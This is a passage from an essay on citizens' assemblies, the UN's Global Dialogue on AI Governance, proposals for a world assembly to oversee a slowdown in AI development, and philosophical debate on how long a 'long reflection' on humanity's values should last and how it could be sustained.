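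The European Commission, which could act on its own, did more. It drew on the proposals for its legislative plans and began to hold citizens' panels regularly. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* counts ten completed panels with about 2,000 people in total, and takes them as proof that citizens can deliberate successfully at a European level. The number of panels is weak evidence of how much effect they had.

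Ireland's Citizens' Assembly led to a change in the constitution. In 2016 the Irish parliament asked a judge and 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, to consider the constitutional ban on most abortions. Parliament resolved that a committee of its members would consider the assembly's report and that the government would answer every recommendation. If the government accepted a recommendation to change the constitution, it would also say when it expected to hold a referendum.

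In April 2017, 64 per cent of the assembly's voting members supported allowing abortion for any reason. The parliamentary committee then recommended repealing the ban, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018, and parliament passed a new abortion law that December.

| Process | What officials promised beforehand | Whose agreement it needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on ride-hailing, 2015 | A ministry would take part | The government | New taxi rules in 2016 |
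| Conference on the Future of Europe, 2021–22 | Each institution would follow up within its powers | Every member state, for treaty changes | New Commission proposals, but no treaty change |
| Ireland's assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | A committee would consider the report, and the government would answer it | Parliament and a majority of voters | A referendum and a new law in 2018 |

The quality of the discussion doesn't explain these differences. The same Irish assembly, with many of the same members, also recommended fixed terms for parliament and changes to how referendums work, and the government did little about either. The government acted on abortion because the question had divided the main parties for decades and many politicians wanted help with it. Governments choose which questions to send to an assembly, so the Irish assembly may have succeeded on abortion partly because the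 government was already prepared to act.

A clear duty to respond also helped, and a leader's personal promise is a poor substitute. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter". He then rejected three of the 149, and the government weakened many others. Members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

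But even a duty to respond can't guarantee a result. A later Irish assembly recommended replacing the constitution's reference to a woman's "life within the home". The government offered voters weaker wording on care than the assembly had wanted, and in 2024 about 74 per cent of them rejected it.

Officials may be more willing to act on a proposal they have helped to write. Members of the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris drafted a bill on homelessness with help from city officials, and the city council passed it in 2024. But officials who help with the drafting can also remove whatever they dislike before the public sees it. Claudia Chwalisz examines this approach in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In the same collection, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam look at online participation under the Obama administration and in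 Singapore, and warn that platforms can attract plenty of activity without giving people real influence.

Companies have found it easy to consult the public and then stop. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and found that it was less biased in some areas than the standard version. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Anthropic's models in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself but not from the public. Landemore also advised OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs, which funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, and says it never came close to matching the company's reach. Neither company had given outsiders the right to demand an answer.

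The European case is the closest comparison to a worldwide deliberation, and the least encouraging. A global treaty would need agreement from many more governments than the EU's 27, and no global electorate could overrule those governments in a referendum.

### The UN's dialogue on AI

The UN now has a forum where every government can discuss AI. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with a scientific panel, in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

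The dialogue exists for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations (2026). It can't order anyone to wait. Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and govern AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions suggest that governments and the other participants want different things from the dialogue, though they don't measure public opinion.

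The most powerful countries have other plans. The US sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. China is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July.

The dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their conclusions on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI has great promise as well as risks, access to it is very unequal, everyone must protect human rights and especially children, and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of these areas is about slowing AI down or postponing any decision.

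The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that makes the UN's dialogue on AI governance legitimate also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have to work towards common understandings on priorities. According to Tanner and colleagues, the General Assembly had not authorised any sessions after that one as of August 2026.

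There is also a "glaring lack of clarity" about the dialogue's purpose, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. Participants at a related event in Geneva told the group that international AI governance had created places to exchange views but had not shown how those views affect decisions. Ireland's parliament avoided this problem by saying in advance who had to respond to the assembly.

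### The campaign for a citizens' track

About 30 organisations support the Citizens' Track on AI and want to put community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. The UN already consults companies, charities and researchers. The track would add people who represent no organisation, some of them chosen by lot.

The campaign mainly argues that without public participation, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Tim Davies, 2026) told the UN that people around the world want to take part in the debate. In Geneva, the campaign held a session at an event for non-governmental groups. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next dialogue, and in September it ran workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use to hold its own assembly. Connected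 by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* says the campaign hopes to connect these assemblies to an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

Earlier assemblies suggest that a promise to respond matters more than a toolkit, though a toolkit will help people deliberate. The campaign could ask the next co-chairs to publish an answer to each recommendation, with reasons, by a fixed date. Governments could still reject a recommendation, so they would give up little by promising this, and the public would learn which governments had done so and why.

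### A world assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. Stokel-Walker reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. According to Hendrix, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans in five polls that year said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected the calls for a slowdown.

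Landemore and Tang published their proposal eleven days after Amodei's appeal. They see two linked races, one between companies and one between the US and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying China would win if the US slowed down. If the race between countries ended, companies would lose that excuse.

To end it, each side needs to see that the other is keeping its word. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness that everyone finds credible. For the witness, they propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

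An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, a question of values that inspectors can't settle by reporting what a model is able to do. At present, the companies answer it for themselves. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies are well suited to setting limits in advance, within which officials can respond quickly, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A world assembly could decide which test results should trigger a slowdown and what would have to change before work resumed. Inspectors would then apply those rules without calling the assembly back each time.

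It is less clear that governments would trust such a witness. An assembly knows only what inspectors tell it, so it can't detect a secret project. The US government might suspect that China was pressuring the Chinese members, and the Chinese government might suspect that American organisers had chosen the experts. Both governments would probably trust their own intelligence agencies more.

The assembly also couldn't enforce its decisions. A month earlier, Landemore had suggested that a global constitution for AI could bind countries as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation instead of courts, though she concedes that plenty of countries violate the declaration every day. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or supplies of computing chips. The threat of losing chips would be weak against the US, whose companies design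 most advanced chips.

This kind of pressure builds up over decades, so it is better suited to getting governments and companies to act on the result than to getting them to wait. A government that ignores a recommendation this year may accept it in ten years, as public opinion changes. But a single violation may end a pause, and shaming the violator afterwards would not restore it.

Organisers could test an assembly on a smaller question before anyone relies on it for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access, so the assembly could hear from those evaluators and report on whether each company had kept its promise. Officials in Washington and Beijing could compare the report with what they knew from their own sources. If both found it accurate, they would have some reason to trust the assembly with a larger question.

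## How long it would take and how it could be kept going

Philosophers have suggested that the reflection could take from a few months to thousands of years. The length matters a great deal because a pause is more likely to hold if it is short.

### From a million years to a few months

Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced their interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, by suggesting hundreds or thousands of years of moral reflection. In the interview itself, MacAskill said 10,000 years. Later that year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested "a million years or something". He estimated that Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, so a million years would be at most 0.2 per cent of the remaining time.

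By 2026 the estimates had shrunk. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports the impression that people in the field now take weeks or months seriously, because they expect AI to speed up reflection along with everything else. But a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a century of intellectual progress into a decade, would only shorten 10,000 years to 1,000. Shortening it to one month would take a 120,000-fold speed-up. Machines might manage that, but people can't read, talk or live that much faster, so an estimate of one month must leave out most of what people would do.

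### Learning facts and changing values

Torges thinks the short estimates treat two activities, learning and becoming, as one. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about questions that have a factual answer. AI can make this far faster by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People would take longer to understand the results, but they could defer to the AI immediately, as they already do with doctors and engineers. Torges expects them to do so once the systems have repeatedly been right.

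Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Suppose an AI simulates a man thinking for a thousand years and tells him he would end up wanting to fill the universe with a particular crystal. He doesn't want that now, and hearing about it won't make him want it. Torges argues that only the experience of getting there could change his values, and he hasn't had it. The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a similar point about becoming a parent, which changes what people care about in ways they can't fully grasp beforehand.

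Torges thinks predictions don't help either. Suppose the AI tells the man that he will give up his career to care for his parents. If he would have done so anyway, the prediction changed nothing. If he does it because he heard the prediction, the AI has made the choice for him. If he would defy any prediction he heard, the AI can't give him a true one. If several predictions would each come true once he heard them, the AI decides his future by choosing which one to tell him.

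He could hand the whole decision to an AI, but he would still have to choose which AI. One would build the crystals he might come to value, another would follow the moral truth whether he liked it or not, and a third would serve the values he has today. Torges, writing for Forethought, concludes that humanity could finish in months only by handing over almost all of its reflection. People would then have to live in a world designed for strangers who had supposedly thought for thousands of years, while still holding their present values themselves.

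Torges is right that hearing a conclusion doesn't make anyone accept it, but help could still speed up the change. Someone who would have come across a decisive argument at sixty could find it at twenty if an AI directed them to it. Torges partly allows for this by comparing the AI's proper role to that of a mentor, coach, friend or artist. The participants in Dallas changed many of their views in a weekend, but most of those changes soon faded, so the slow part may be making a change last.

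Switzerland offers a rough idea of how fast a whole population can change its mind. In 1959, 67 per cent of the men who voted rejected giving women the vote in national elections. In 1971, 66 per cent accepted it. Younger men had replaced perhaps a fifth of the electorate by then. Even if each of them voted yes in place of someone who had voted no, that would explain only about 20 points of the 33-point rise in support. Unless turnout changed a great deal, many men had changed their minds within twelve years.

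### If there are moral truths to find

MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If moral realism is correct, an AI might discover moral truths the way it discovers theorems, and much of the reflection would consist of learning them.

Torges replies that people would still have to care. Many people already believe factory farming is wrong and eat the meat anyway. Reflection would consist of learning alone only if moral truths exist and anyone who grasps one is overwhelmingly moved to act on it, which is a narrow position. Moral realism could still shorten the process if people wanted to follow the truth and the AI could explain it.

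MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism but told the Future of Life Institute that it would be "quite a reckless thing" to have AI systems work out what is right and then do it. MacAskill also said that if well-informed people with vast amounts of time all reached the same moral view, that would support the idea that there is a moral truth to find. If they didn't, MacAskill would become more suspicious of that idea.

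The test works only if people reach their views separately. Suppose twenty groups consider a yes-or-no question that has no right answer, and each is equally likely to say yes or no. If they decide separately, the chance that all twenty agree is about 1 in 500,000. But if they all consult the same AI, they may agree because it persuaded them. Organisers would need groups with different advisers and, as far as possible, different cultures, which takes more people but not more years.

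On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility with MacAskill that past moral progress was luck, in which case a thousand more years of change could undo it. MacAskill answered that moral change isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. If views did change at random, a longer process would let them drift further. Their typical distance from today's views would grow with the square root of time, so it would be ten times as great after 10,000 years as after 100. A long reflection is worth having only if good reasons influence people's views more than chance and fashion do.

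### Choosing how to reflect

Someone who doubts there are moral truths can still say that people should value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, with full information and plenty of time. In his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that none has a special claim to be the right one.

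A woman might wonder whether she owes more to her family than to strangers. One version of her could spend a century reading every argument alone and conclude that everyone counts equally, while another could spend a century raising children and nursing neighbours and conclude that family comes first. Each would think her own century was the better preparation. The woman could ask which method an ideal version of herself would choose, but she would first have to decide what makes a version ideal.

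Combining the answers doesn't remove the problem because she would have to choose how to weight them, as Torges points out. Even if every version of her agreed, she would know only where reflection leads, and could still ask why those future selves should have authority over her now.

The choice of method is a serious problem for a reflection that an AI completes in a month, because whoever chooses the method determines much of the result before anyone has seen where it leads. A slower process also needs rules, but people can notice how the rules affect them and revise the rules. Some methods are also better than others. Most people would reject one that relied on lies or threats, whatever conclusion it led to. Different communities could use different methods, and where they reached the same conclusion, the choice of method would matter less.

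### Values that may conflict for ever

Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker doubts that there is one best way to organise a civilisation. Berlin thought that real goods can be incompatible, and that no society can have all of them in full. Stocker's example is the conflict between classical and Christian ideals, which two thousand years of shared history have not reconciled. Even within the classical world, Athens offered broad participation in politics while Sparta offered discipline and service, and no city could have been both. Stocker says people may agree on something like the Golden Rule, but that it is too basic to settle how a civilisation should be organised.

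If Berlin was right, waiting for everyone to agree on the best future would take for ever, but people could still agree on what to avoid. Berlin wrote that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering.

People could also divide the universe. MacAskill mentioned this option in 2018, suggesting roughly a thousand galaxies for each of ten billion people, who could then trade. Agreeing on shares might take much less time than agreeing on values. He worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might not find it. Division also fails where people care what others do with their shares, since someone who thinks slavery is wrong will object to it even in another galaxy.

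### Whether a halted society would think worse

The pause itself might damage people's reasoning. War and commerce punish some errors, since an army can lose by misjudging its enemy and a firm can go bankrupt by misjudging its customers. If a society ended competition, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable, raised people's status or frightened doubters into silence. If it also ended growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight over shares.

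Ord's version would let ordinary progress continue, but economic growth can't continue at an ordinary pace for 10,000 years. At 2 per cent a year, an economy grows about sevenfold in a century. In 10,000 years it would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of a very long reflection would therefore have to pass with little growth, even if its rules allowed more.

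However, competition rewards beliefs that help people win, and those needn't be morally right. Slave-owning societies fought and traded successfully for thousands of years. The objection is more convincing when applied to habits of thought, because people who have to build working bridges learn to follow evidence and may carry that habit into ethics.

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* suggests fairly free migration as one check, since people tend to leave societies that treat them badly. But a society that lived off its neighbours might attract plenty of migrants too. Another check would be to have participants forecast events every year, and to publish how accurate their forecasts were. If accuracy fell over several decades, people might be losing touch with reality.

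### Starting with one month

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* sets out MacAskill's idea of beginning with a short period of reflection and letting the people involved extend it, so nobody has to decide at the start whether it should last a month or a millennium. A country that led in AI could pause development for a month, perhaps without losing its lead, and then decide whether it needed another. Or it could invite representatives of every country to a one-month convention on how to govern a world with advanced AI. The representatives might adopt a constitution that lasted a year, then renegotiate it with better advice from AI.

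The idea is the benign counterpart of a danger MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure it for the next twenty, and then the next forty.

Efforts to extend temporary arms-control commitments have both succeeded and failed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. President Eisenhower at first offered to stop for one year, but the pause lasted almost three, until the Soviet Union resumed testing.

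If a process began with a one-month term and each later term were twice as long as the one before, it would pass 10,000 years in its seventeenth term, after 16 renewals. If each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 16 would succeed is 44 per cent. With yearly renewals, the process would have the same chance of reaching only its seventeenth year. But the last of the doubled terms would run for about 5,500 years, and it is hard to see why anyone should agree to that in advance.

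The founders would also have to decide what happens if members can't agree on an extension. Slightly more than a third of members could end the pause if renewing it takes a two-thirds vote, or keep it going for ever, as Hanson fears, if stopping it does. It would be safer to have separate rules for the organisation and the pause. The organisation's powers should lapse unless members renew them, so that officials can't entrench themselves, while each irreversible step on the list should stay off limits until people approve it.

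### A permanent council in Belgium

The permanent citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium is a small example of a standing process. The parliament of this self-governing region of about 80,000 people set up the council by law in 2019. The council's 24 members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. Their replacements have already sat in one of the region's citizens' assemblies.

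For each topic, the council calls an assembly of 25 to 50 residents, drawn by lot. The assembly presents its recommendations to parliament. A committee and the responsible minister must answer each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. A later public meeting reviews what they have done. The first assemblies dealt with care for the sick and elderly, inclusion in schools, and housing.

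The pandemic interrupted the first assembly soon after it began, but the process resumed and has since replaced its whole council several times. This suggests that a citizens' body can outlast its founders if it has staff, a legal basis and overlapping terms. Because terms overlap, new council members always join 16 people who know how it works. But each assembly takes up a new topic and finishes within months, so the region has not tested whether citizens can work on one hard question for decades. Parliament also has the final say and could repeal the law.

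People in a larger population also have less chance of serving. If the region seats 50 people a year and about 1,000 residents reach adulthood each year, one in twenty will serve at some point. A world assembly that seated 10,000 people a year would reach about one person in 13,000, so most people would know it only from the news, as they know parliaments.

### Rounds, newcomers and old questions

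A standing process can work in fixed rounds or revise its conclusions continually, as Habermolt does. Continual revision can include a new argument immediately, but a text that keeps changing is hard to audit. Fixed rounds give everyone the same text to judge on a set date. Organisers can easily combine the two by keeping discussion open and freezing the results every few years. Long gaps between each person's turns would reduce fatigue.

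People must be able to reopen questions. Otherwise, the Swiss vote of 1959 against women's suffrage would have been final. But repeated votes are dangerous when one outcome is irreversible. Suppose a bad proposal has a 5 per cent chance of passing in any year because of an unusual sample or a temporary mood. If its supporters bring it back every year for fifty years, it has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once. If it had to pass three years running, with new participants each time, its chance of succeeding within those fifty years would drop to about 0.6 per cent. A decision to wait doesn't need this protection, because people can reverse it at the next round.

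Over a long reflection, all the original participants would die and others would take their place. People who grew up with a conclusion may accept it because they never heard the case against it, so each generation should hear the losing side's best arguments and vote again. Stocker thought longer lives might keep people committed, but they could also slow the process down if older people kept control and rarely changed their minds. Torges thinks changes in values may take whole generations.

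### When to stop

Stocker asks why people who were enjoying a 10,000-year philosophy project would ever want to end it. One reason is that waiting carries risks of its own. Suppose humanity's best current plan has a 50 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and reflection halves that chance every *h* years. Suppose also that each year brings a risk *r* of disaster, such as a group breaking the pause and imposing its own plan. The chance of a good outcome after *t* years is then

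e^(−rt) × (1 − ½ × 2^(−t/h))

and the best time to stop is when this is highest:

| Time for reflection to halve the chance of error | Yearly risk 0.01% | Yearly risk 0.1% | Yearly risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 100 years | 510 years | 200 years | Don't wait |
| 1,000 years | 2,000 years | Don't wait | Don't wait |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement about length depends on. If reflection is mostly learning, the top row is closer to the truth and a decade may be enough. If it is mostly becoming, the lower rows apply, and a long wait makes sense only in a very safe world. In the bottom row, waiting 10,000 years would be best only if the yearly risk were about 1 in 3 million. Even where the table favors not waiting, acting at once would go wrong half the time, so it would be better to reduce the risk first, as Ord proposed.

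Nobody can observe the chance of error directly, so organisers would have to rely on signs such as whether new arguments still change the result. If 300 separate assemblies in a row heard the best new objections and none overturned the conclusion, organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of the next assembly overturning it was below 1 per cent. At ten assemblies a year, they would need thirty years to reach that confidence, and they still could not rule out an error that all the assemblies shared.

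The required majority could also fall with time. A step such as sending out probes that nobody can recall might need 90 per cent support in the first century, 75 per cent in the second and a simple majority after that. A small group could delay the step for a long time but not for ever. Approval would lift the ban on that step only, and people could go on deliberating about the others.
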